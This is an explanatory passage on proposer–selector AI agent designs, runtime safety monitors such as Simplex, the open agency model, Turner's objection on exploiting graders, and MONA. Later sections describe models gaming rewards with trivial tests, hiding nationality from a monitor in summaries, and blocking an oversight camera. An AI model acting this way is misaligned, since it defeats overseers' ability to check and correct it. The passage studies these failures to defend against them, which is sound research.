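|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, no hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

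MRS.Q repairs the damage on every benchmark, but it clearly beats all the alternatives only on humanoids with hands, which have the most joints to control. On Gym, its lead over MR.Q without search is within the margin of error, and on the DeepMind Control Suite it scores slightly lower. Chang and colleagues suggest that overestimation is milder in that suite because its tasks give frequent rewards and don't end early. Taking the minimum over the value functions matters most on the other benchmarks. With two value functions instead of ten, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on humanoids with hands.

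Adding search safely therefore requires both an accurate world model and a value function that is accurate for the plans the search prefers, which are often plans the policy would not have tried.

### Planning in training, acting without it

A developer can also use planning to train a policy and then let the policy act alone. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied which uses of planning matter most in MuZero, whose tree search supplies targets for training the policy and chooses actions both while the agent gathers experience and in the final test. The researchers switched these uses on and off in eight tasks and measured performance on a scale from 0% for an untrained network to 100% for the full system.

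A version that looked only one step ahead reached 46.7%. Using deeper search only to compute the training targets raised this to 68.5%, and using search only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7%. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that planning contributes most while the agent learns. Looking two steps ahead worked surprisingly well even in Go. On new mazes in a small version of Pac-Man, planning with a good model compensated for slight differences from the training mazes but didn't produce strong generalisation by itself.

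Newer work goes further and replaces the search with a policy that learns from recordings. The policy in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, GC-IDM, takes the latent of the current image, the latent of the goal image and the number of steps left, and outputs the next action. For a training example, the program picks a moment $t$ in a recording and treats the frame $h$ steps later as the goal. The policy $g$ learns to reproduce the recorded action by reducing

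$$\lVert g(z_t, z_{t+h}, h) - a_t \rVert^2.$$

GC-IDM has 1.5 million parameters and trains in about 20 minutes per task. In tests with 200 attempts per task, it did at least as well as a cross-entropy search using the same frozen encoder:

| Task | GC-IDM | Search |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 100% | 84.0% |
| PushT | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Cube | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Reacher | 99.7% | 70.3% |

Search did better only on PushT in a smaller test. Finding a valid path was harder than finding the actions to follow it. An earlier version of the policy could recover the action between two consecutive frames almost perfectly, but it planned badly when it had to follow a straight line through the latent space to the goal.

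*INTACT* (Sun, Geng et al., 2026) trains the encoder, world model and policy together. It trains the policy on each recorded action with two goals, the next latent and the final latent in the clip. The policy learns what an action does from the first goal, and the second resembles the goals it will receive in use. With one encoder shared by four tasks, the success rate was 68.2% when training used only the next latent, 84.9% with only the final latent, and 91.2% with both.

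They also trained a separate model for each task and tested how much search added. These are averages over the same four tasks as in the previous table:

| Method | Candidates | Time per plan | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search without the policy | 9,000 | 1,650 ms | 80.9% |
| Search starting from the policy's plan | 9,000 | 1,480 ms | 94.6% |
| Policy alone | 0 | 4–5 ms | 95.6% |
| Small search around the policy's plan | 384 | 203 ms | 96.6% |

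The large search takes about 300 times as long as the policy alone and does no better. The small search raises success by a point here, but it lowered success from 91.2% to 90.5% when the tasks shared an encoder. The policy, however, learned only from successful expert recordings, so it may not recover if it strays too far from them. Like the cross-entropy method, it can also average two good options into a bad one.

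GC-IDM and INTACT both take an image of the goal as input, so they can pursue new goals without retraining. This reduces one of the main advantages of separating plan generation from action choice. A selector can still apply rules that a goal image can't specify, such as a battery limit or a forbidden area, as soon as someone writes them down.

Some designs fall between full search and no search. The controller in *LePlanner* (2026) learns the search procedure in advance, using a frozen world model. *LeFlow* (2026) describes a generator that proposes whole paths through the latent space and a world model that checks those paths with rollouts.

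### Whether a policy needs to imagine the future

World action models raise a narrower question, because most of them predict a future without comparing it with others. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, asked whether such a model benefits from generating future images when it acts, or only from having learned to generate them. They built several versions on the same video generator:

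| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Learns to predict video, acts without generating it (Fast-WAM) | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Generates video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Generates video first, then derives actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Never learns to predict video | 83.8% | 93.5% |

For Fast-WAM, learning to predict video during training mattered far more than generating it at test time. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds per decision, compared with 810 for the version that generates video first. On a real towel-folding task, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time.

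*iWAM* (Kapoor, Sobol Mark et al., 2026) repeated the comparison in unfamiliar settings and got a very different result. Both kinds of model were trained on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings from 564 scenes, and tested in environments that the recordings didn't include. In simulation, Fast-WAM succeeded 9.2% of the time, compared with 96.7% for a model that generated the future first. On real robots, the figures were 13.3% and 80.0%. Fast-WAM often handled the wrong object or gave up on the right one after a missed grasp. The gap was much smaller on altered versions of LIBERO tasks, at 51.3% to 54.4% when the video model and the action network were trained separately.

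Both studies can be right. A policy can learn to map the current image directly to an action when the test conditions resemble its training. In a new setting, the generated future seems to provide knowledge from the video model that the direct mapping lacks.

Kapoor and colleagues then looked for a way to keep this benefit without generating the video. A video generator based on flow matching turns random noise into a clip, and each clip corresponds to one particular noise sample. Their system, iWAM, works as follows:

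1. In training, a network maps the real future clip back to its noise in one step.
2. The same network starts from that noise and takes one step towards the clip.
3. An action network learns to output the recorded actions from the internal features of this second step.
4. When the robot runs, the system draws random noise and needs only the step towards a clip.

Training starts from the matching noise because random noise could correspond to a different future. The action network would then receive input showing a hand reaching for one side of a cup while learning the actions for reaching the other. iWAM succeeded 93.3% of the time in the simulated DROID tests, with about one sixth of the delay of full video generation, and a variant reached 85.0% on real robots.

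iWAM still imagines one possible future per decision, though only partially, and doesn't score it against others. These results are therefore evidence for prediction more than for selection.

### Training a selector instead of a better policy

Extra data and computation can go into the policy or into a selector that chooses among its proposals. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for VLAs that misunderstand instructions. Before the robot moves, a vision-language model rewrites the instruction in eight ways. The VLA then proposes five action sequences for each wording, giving 40 candidates per decision.

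The selector, CoVer, turns the image and the original instruction into one vector and each action sequence into another, then scores the pair by how well the two vectors align. It is trained only on successful recordings, to score a recorded action higher with its own instruction than with other instructions from the same batch. The system picks the wording of the instruction whose candidate action sequences have the highest average score, then picks the highest-scoring candidate for that wording. CoVer uses no world model, so it scores actions without predicting their results.

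In simulated scenes like those in training, fine-tuning the VLA on reworded instructions raised its success rate from 41.5% to 44%. Adding CoVer to the unmodified VLA beat fine-tuning by 15 percentage points in these scenes and by 12 points in scenes with unfamiliar clutter. Combining the two worked best, with success rates of 65.5% in the familiar scenes and 62.0% in the cluttered ones. The gains of 22 and 13 points in the paper's abstract seem to compare this combination with fine-tuning alone. Picking a wording at random, rather than by CoVer's scores, gave 42.3% and 28.7%, close to the unmodified VLA, so CoVer's gains depended on the scores.

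The tests used deliberately awkward instructions, which suit this method because rewording them produces candidates that aim at different objects. In the oracle study of kitchen tasks, by contrast, most decisions would have ended the same way whichever candidate the robot chose. CoVer is also slower with more candidates, taking 453 milliseconds to generate and score 16, compared with 63 for one.

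In 2023, PDM-Closed, a split driving planner with no learned components, beat the learned planners in interactive simulation. It generates trajectories that follow the lane at several speeds and sideways offsets, simulates each one, and picks the best using a hand-written score. An early version of PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned module to PDM-Closed, won that year's nuPlan planning challenge. Hydra-MDP and SparseDriveV2, both described above, later replaced the simulation with networks that predict such scores, but they still select from a list of trajectories.

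Language-model agents also do better when they explicitly compare options, at least over short horizons. The agent SimuRA describes the state of a website in words, simulates several high-level actions and scores the predicted states before it acts. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports that SimuRA consistently completed more web tasks than an agent that wrote out its plan without simulating it. WebDreamer, which also has a language model simulate each option, did worse as it looked further ahead.

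### Comparing plans inside a network

An end-to-end policy may also weigh alternatives internally. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. The network learned by trial and error, using rewards but no world model.

They first showed that the agent's internal activity contains information about planned moves. They then traced how these plans form and edited them directly to check that the agent's behaviour changed too. The planning process closely resembles a search that works from both ends of the problem at once and explores several paths in parallel. The agent also plays better when it gets extra computation before it moves, and this ability appeared in training at the same time as the internal plans.

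A split agent compares plans explicitly, while a single end-to-end policy does so implicitly. A policy that plans internally can also use extra computation on hard decisions. But its goals, predictions and choices are mixed together in the same weights, so an engineer can't swap in a new objective or a better world model.

This suggests that a single policy works better when recordings cover the situations it will meet and the goal has a fixed form that it can take as input. In those conditions, GC-IDM and INTACT matched or beat far slower searches. An explicit selector seems more useful when the rules change, or when the policy's proposals lead to different results that the scores can distinguish. A full search seems better when the policy rarely proposes anything good but the world model is still accurate, as on the variants of familiar tasks in Meta-World.

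### A planner that steps in when the policy falters

Many robots face familiar situations most of the time and difficult ones occasionally. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a policy act by default and bring in a planner only when the policy stops making progress. The system needs no access to the policy's weights.

A monitor estimates how close the policy is to finishing the task. It learns from 200 attempts by the policy at each task, labelled only as successes or failures, with the rule

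$$V(s) = (1-\gamma) + \gamma \min\{l(s),\, V(s')\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $l(s)$ is −1 at the goal and +1 elsewhere. Low values are good. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state ten steps before a success gets about −0.79, one 100 steps before gets about 0.28, and every state in an endless failure gets 1.

A control cycle then runs as follows:

1. The monitor averages its last three estimates and compares them with a threshold.
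2. If the average is below the threshold, the policy continues.
3. If it is above, the planner asks the policy for its next actions and draws variations that follow the patterns in recorded movements.
4. A small world model rolls out each variation, and the planner uses the cross-entropy method to find the one with the lowest total $V$.
5. The robot carries out the first few actions, and the monitor checks again whether the policy can take over.

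The threshold starts high and falls over the first few seconds, because at that point the robot is still far from the goal even if all is going well.

The planner only looks for a state from which the policy is likely to finish the task. This avoids much of the mismatch that Chang and colleagues found, because the value function was trained on the policy's own attempts and the same policy takes over again after the correction.

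Crosby and colleagues tested this on ten LIBERO tasks with altered starting positions, using the vision-language-action model $\pi_{0.5}$ as the policy. Over 3,000 attempts, success rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. The monitor intervened in 94% of the attempts that the policy would have failed and in 16% of those it would have completed. The planner turned 369 failures into successes but caused 102 attempts to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. In one task, the policy often opened the wrong drawer, and corrections raised the success rate by 27 percentage points. In another, the world model predicted successful grasps of a thin wine bottle that the robot then knocked over, and the success rate fell by one percentage point.

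On four of the tasks, they compared the method with other uses of the same attempts:

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 65.2% |
| New policy trained from the attempts (two methods) | 39.6% and 42.2% |
| Original policy fine-tuned on its successes | 78.2% |
| Original policy with planner | 80.9% |
| Fine-tuned policy with planner | 79.8% |

The planner did about as well as a policy with all 3.3 billion parameters fine-tuned, though the planner's world model also learned from 53 minutes of human demonstrations. Adding the planner to the fine-tuned policy raised the success rate on the wrong-drawer task from 81.0% to 95.3%, but lowered it from 75.3% to 66.0% on a task of opening a drawer and putting a bowl inside.

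In tests with a real robot arm opening a lunchbox, the success rate rose from 40% over 120 attempts to 60% over 50. All 16 attempts without an intervention succeeded, as did 14 of the 34 with at least one. The monitor therefore missed no failures, and the remaining failures occurred because the system did not find a correction that worked. Each planning cycle took 108 milliseconds, compared with 180 for the policy itself.

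The simulated results also give a rough idea of when such a planner is worth adding. It rescued about 45% of the policy's failures and spoiled about 4.7% of its successes. If a policy fails in a fraction $f$ of attempts, the planner helps when

$$0.45\,f > 0.047\,(1-f),$$

so at these rates the policy would have to fail more than about 9% of the time. The rates vary between tasks, and a good monitor lowers the bar by staying inactive when the policy is doing well. On a task where the policy already succeeded 98% of the time, the monitor intervened in only 5 of 300 attempts, and the planner gained one success without spoiling any.

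## Inspecting and vetoing plans before they are carried out

The operator of the bridge drone can read the same table of routes as the selector and veto a route before take-off. If an end-to-end policy flew the drone, the operator would see only one command at a time. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, says it avoids relying on one network to turn sensor data directly into steering because people can't easily tell how such a network reaches its decisions. A separate system in Waymo's cars monitors every trajectory the driving model proposes.

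### What an inspector can see

At each decision, a split agent can record its candidate plans, their predicted outcomes and their scores. An inspector can search the plans for forbidden actions before the agent acts, and later compare the predictions with what happened. If the scoring rule is a written formula, like the driving score with its separate terms for collisions and progress, the inspector can also recompute each score and find the term that determined the choice.

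Learned components make these records harder to read. Singh could read an agent's position from a world model's latents, but had to know in advance to look for position. A learned value function may give one route 0.83 and another 0.79 without indicating why. If its training data favoured speed over care, that preference does not appear anywhere in the code.

A proposer can have hidden preferences too, because it can affect the result by leaving out plans, even if every plan it offers is unobjectionable. There may also be too many plans to read. When a cross-entropy search runs 9,000 rollouts per decision, a person has time to review at most the last few candidates, after the scorer has removed the rest.

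The value of a check also depends on whether the proposer learns from it. A proposer trained by expert iteration learns from the selector's choices, including its mistakes, whereas a fixed proposer, such as Hydra-MDP's library of trajectories, does not.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture limits the harm a planner can do, even if nobody understands the planner. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, explained it in a 2001 paper. Foo's slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarise that paper.

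Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* introduces the idea with a sorting problem. A programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that is provably correct. A small verified module lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change them, then checks that they are in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct no matter who wrote the fast program.

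A robot's commands are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is the right one. Simplex checks instead whether the robot could still recover after carrying it out:

1. **Set the limits.** Engineers write down the constraints that the system must never break. The states that meet all of them are the admissible states.
2. **Build a fallback.** They design a simple controller and verify it.
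3. **Find the recovery region.** These are the states from which the fallback can keep the system admissible and bring it back to a stable condition.
4. **Check each command.** The untrusted planner proposes a command, and a monitor works out which state it would lead to.
5. **Execute or switch.** If that state lies in the recovery region, the system carries out the command. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

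For systems with roughly linear dynamics, engineers can calculate the recovery region as an ellipsoid, $x^\top P x \le 1$, where $x$ is the distance from the target state in each dimension. They choose the matrix $P$ so that $x^\top P x$ keeps shrinking while the fallback is in control, which means a system that starts inside the ellipsoid stays inside it. Standard software can find the largest such ellipsoid that fits within the limits.

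The monitor has to switch well before the system reaches a limit. Suppose the drone is 8 metres from a pier and flying towards it at 4 metres per second. The fallback brakes at 2 m/s² until the drone hovers, so stopping from speed $v$ takes $v^2/4$ metres. The planner issues a new command every half second:

| Command | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
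| Hold speed | 4 m/s | 6 m | 4 m | Accepts |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 5 m/s | 5.75 m | 6.25 m | Switches to the fallback |

The second command wouldn't hit the pier within the half second, but it would make a collision unavoidable.

Sha also argued for putting effort into a reliable check instead of into several planners that vote. In his model, a program of complexity $C$ that took effort $E$ to develop works with probability $e^{-C/E}$. With $C = 1$ and $E = 10$, one program works 90% of the time. If three teams split that effort equally, each of their programs works 74% of the time, and a majority vote is right 83% of the time even if their faults are independent. With a perfect check that tries the three programs in turn, the system works 98% of the time.

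### What Simplex guarantees

If its assumptions hold, a Simplex system never leaves the admissible states, whatever the planner does. Sha lists three properties engineers have to verify: faults in the planner cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, the fallback runs on time, and the fallback works despite every fault the engineers have allowed for. The system also has to start inside the recovery region, and the monitor needs an accurate state estimate and a good model of how the system moves. Engineers often lack such a model for chemical plants, so they may have to find the recovery region by experiment.

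The system also needs a safe fallback. This is typically a simple stop or another basic manoeuvre, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Stopping isn't safe for every robot, as the hovering drone showed.

The Boeing 777 applies the principle with two flight controllers. The normal controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The second uses the simpler control laws of the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the states that the second can stabilise. *GURU* (2026) notes that more recent work extends the pattern to spacecraft.

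Some cars have a similar arrangement. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani describes the software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which runs an end-to-end driving model in parallel with a classical safety system. Kani doesn't explain when one overrules the other, so it is hard to tell how closely the design follows Simplex. Waymo's monitor differs importantly from Simplex because it is an AI system rather than a simple verified program.

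Simplex enforces only the limits that someone has written down. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area, and tested each method over 108 runs. The car completed 44% of its missions without a monitor. A Simplex monitor that checked for collisions and similar dangers left this rate unchanged, because a car can skip a checkpoint safely. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission raised the rate to 73%.

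### When the check can be wrong

Many newer monitors check each proposed action with a test that is usually right, and let the planner try again after a rejection. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly this can fail. Suppose every candidate is unsafe and the test wrongly accepts each one with probability 5%. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 40% with ten candidates and 92% with fifty. This is the coverage formula from the section on proposers, with the monitor's mistakes counted as "successes".

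Wan and colleagues prove that a guarantee can hold for every possible proposer if the monitor works differently. Before each decision, it computes a set of permitted actions, and the agent can carry out only an action from that set or the fallback. The relevant risk is the probability $\alpha_t$ that the set at step $t$ contains any unsafe action at all, because the worst possible proposer would always pick that action. Over $T$ steps,

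$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the remaining risk in the fallback and the safety analysis behind it.

The proposer doesn't appear in this bound, so the bound holds whether the proposer is fixed or trained on the monitor's decisions, although a bad proposer will trigger the fallback more often. The monitor must not relax its checks because of anything the proposer reports, such as high confidence in a plan.

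Poor sensors limit what any monitor can achieve. Suppose a route is safe unless a thin cable hangs across it, and the drone's camera can barely detect the cable. Let $\delta$ measure how different the camera's readings are with and without the cable, from 0 for identical to 1 for perfectly distinguishable. If the monitor permits the route with probability at most $\alpha$ when the cable is there, and refuses it with probability at most $\beta$ when it isn't, then

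$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta$ is at least 0.85, so a monitor that cautious can't be guaranteed to permit the safe route more than 15% of the time. The operator can avoid the problem by choosing a route that is safe either way.

### The open agency model

Eric Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), applies the separation to much larger tasks, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Nobody can calculate a recovery region for a drug programme, so Drexler relies on people and on other AI systems to judge the plans. The work divides into four roles:

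- **Proposers** are generative models that produce varied plans on request. Most of the plans go unused.
- **Critics** are independent systems that compare the plans and help people choose.
- **Implementers** carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a set time and budget.
- **Monitors** evaluate the results and guide revisions.

Drexler contrasts an open agency with a single agent that plans and acts to pursue its own goals. Such an agent might resist changes to those goals and keep its plans to itself. In an open agency, the goal is part of the request, so people can change it by asking for something else. The proposers also have to write their plans down, because other systems will carry them out. Drexler acknowledges that people may not understand every plan that a machine can execute, and suggests rejecting badly explained ones.

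One large AI system could fill several of the model's roles, but it might then miss its own mistakes. In the comments, one reader objected that people would be too slow to supervise some tasks, and that a group of mostly well-behaved systems could still go wrong together, for instance through pressure to obtain larger budgets. Another replied that AI critics could do most of the evaluation, using perhaps 10 to 20 times the computation.

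Drexler's examples of proposers are models trained to predict text or images, which are close to the case of a fixed proposer. Their plans would contain ordinary mistakes, many of which independent critics should catch. If a developer trained the proposers on the critics' verdicts, the plans would become more likely to win approval, whether or not they improved. Such training would also push explanations written to help the reader toward winning approval.

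### Turner's objection

In the 2022 essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, written with Garrett Baker, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that this pressure makes some designs unworkable. The essay considers an actor that proposes plans and a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the actor's goal is a high grade, a plan that the grader mistakenly rates highly is as good as one that produces diamonds. The actor therefore has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes, and a more capable actor will find more of them.

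Turner compares two children, one who cares about working hard and one who cares about what his mother would judge to be hard work. They behave alike at first. As the second child understands his mother better, he finds ways to earn her approval without working, which the first child has no reason to look for.

This goes further than the optimizer's curse, in which the winning plan benefits from a lucky error, because here the search targets the grader's errors. Turner doubts that anyone can build a grader that withstands such a search, and expects that making the grader more capable won't help enough if the actor improves too.

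The objection doesn't apply to every use of a grader. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the most appealing isn't searching for whatever would get the highest possible rating. Turner also distinguishes an agent that aims for high grades from one that received grades during training, since training on grades may instill other goals. When a commenter objected that AI systems will need the benefits of planning, Turner replied that the criticism was of designs that need a grader with no exploitable errors, not of planning itself.

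A short calculation shows how much depends on the proposer. Suppose a share $p$ of its plans are harmful but would get the top score. If the selector picks the best of $K$ independent candidates, the coverage formula gives its chance of picking a harmful one:

| Proposer | $p$ | $K = 16$ | $K = 9{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.01% | 0.16% | 59% |
| After training on the scores, for example | 10% | 81% | nearly 100% |

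Turner's objection is weak when the proposer is fixed and there are few candidates. It becomes strong again when the search is wide, even if the proposer stays fixed. Training the proposer on the scores can be worse, because it raises $p$ itself, and the selector can't detect the increase if it can't recognise the harmful plans. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) likewise argues that a system is more likely to exploit a checker that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with the system's goal.

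### Limiting the search

One reply to Turner is to search less hard for the top score. Quantilisation, for example, picks a plan at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of what the proposer would normally offer. This makes no plan more than $1/q$ times as likely to be chosen as it was to be proposed. With $q = 10\%$, the fixed proposer's harmful plans have at most a 0.1% chance of being chosen, however many plans the agent samples to find the best tenth.

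Developers often regularise a trained proposer by penalising its policy for moving too far from its starting point. This slows the rise in $p$.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, see weaknesses in both quantilisation and regularisation. It is hard to choose the right fraction of plans for quantilisation, or the right set to take it from. Regularisation measures how much the policy has changed, which isn't directly connected to how dangerous it has become. The strength of regularisation is especially hard to set when the overseer can't detect the failures.

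### Approving steps in advance

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose changing what the proposer learns from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. An early step that makes a later evaluation easier to pass therefore earns credit, even if nobody would have approved of it. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each action $a_t$ on only two quantities:

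$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t).$$

The first is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step. The overseer can prevent the agent from learning a harmful strategy, even without recognising it, by not rewarding the strategy's opening moves.

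Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two language-model experiments, both methods used the same rewards. In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA received a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. They repeated the comparison with ten random seeds.

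The second experiment bears on whether written plans are easy to inspect. The model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to hide the nationality in the wording of its summaries, and scored higher than it could have without that information. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing only the nationality on the applications greatly reduced the model's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its score.

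In the third setting, a simple grid world, an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera with one box to score twice, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do well, but there was often still a range of step counts at which it solved the task without blocking the camera.

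### Approval based on rollouts

The source of the approval matters. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the result of a rollout, in which a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. The agent again learned to pass on the nationality, this time to the frozen model.

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to lose most of its benefit if approval is based on simulated outcomes and the simulation uses the agent's own policy for the remaining steps. A selector that scores an action by predicting what follows works in much the same way, so the rollouts that help an agent choose between plans can be a poor source of training rewards for its proposer. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safer to have an overseer predict how useful an action will be without watching the rest of the episode.

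MONA changes training, so it does not affect a fixed proposer, although an overseer can still judge that proposer's plans in advance. When the proposer is trained, MONA removes the incentive to set up a later reward but not the incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. In the programming experiment, for example, a model could still write code that simply returns the answers its tests expect.

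Step size therefore matters. If the proposer submits a whole plan for one approval, the plan is a single step, and Turner's objection applies in full. Shorter steps reduce the problem, and Turner accepts that it should be mild when there are few possible actions. But Turner thinks even three paragraphs of text give a capable agent enough options to find one that fools the overseer.

Short steps and advance approval also exclude good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. The researchers therefore recommended better monitoring for the systems of early 2025 and proposed MONA for later ones whose plans people can no longer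 reliably judge by their results.
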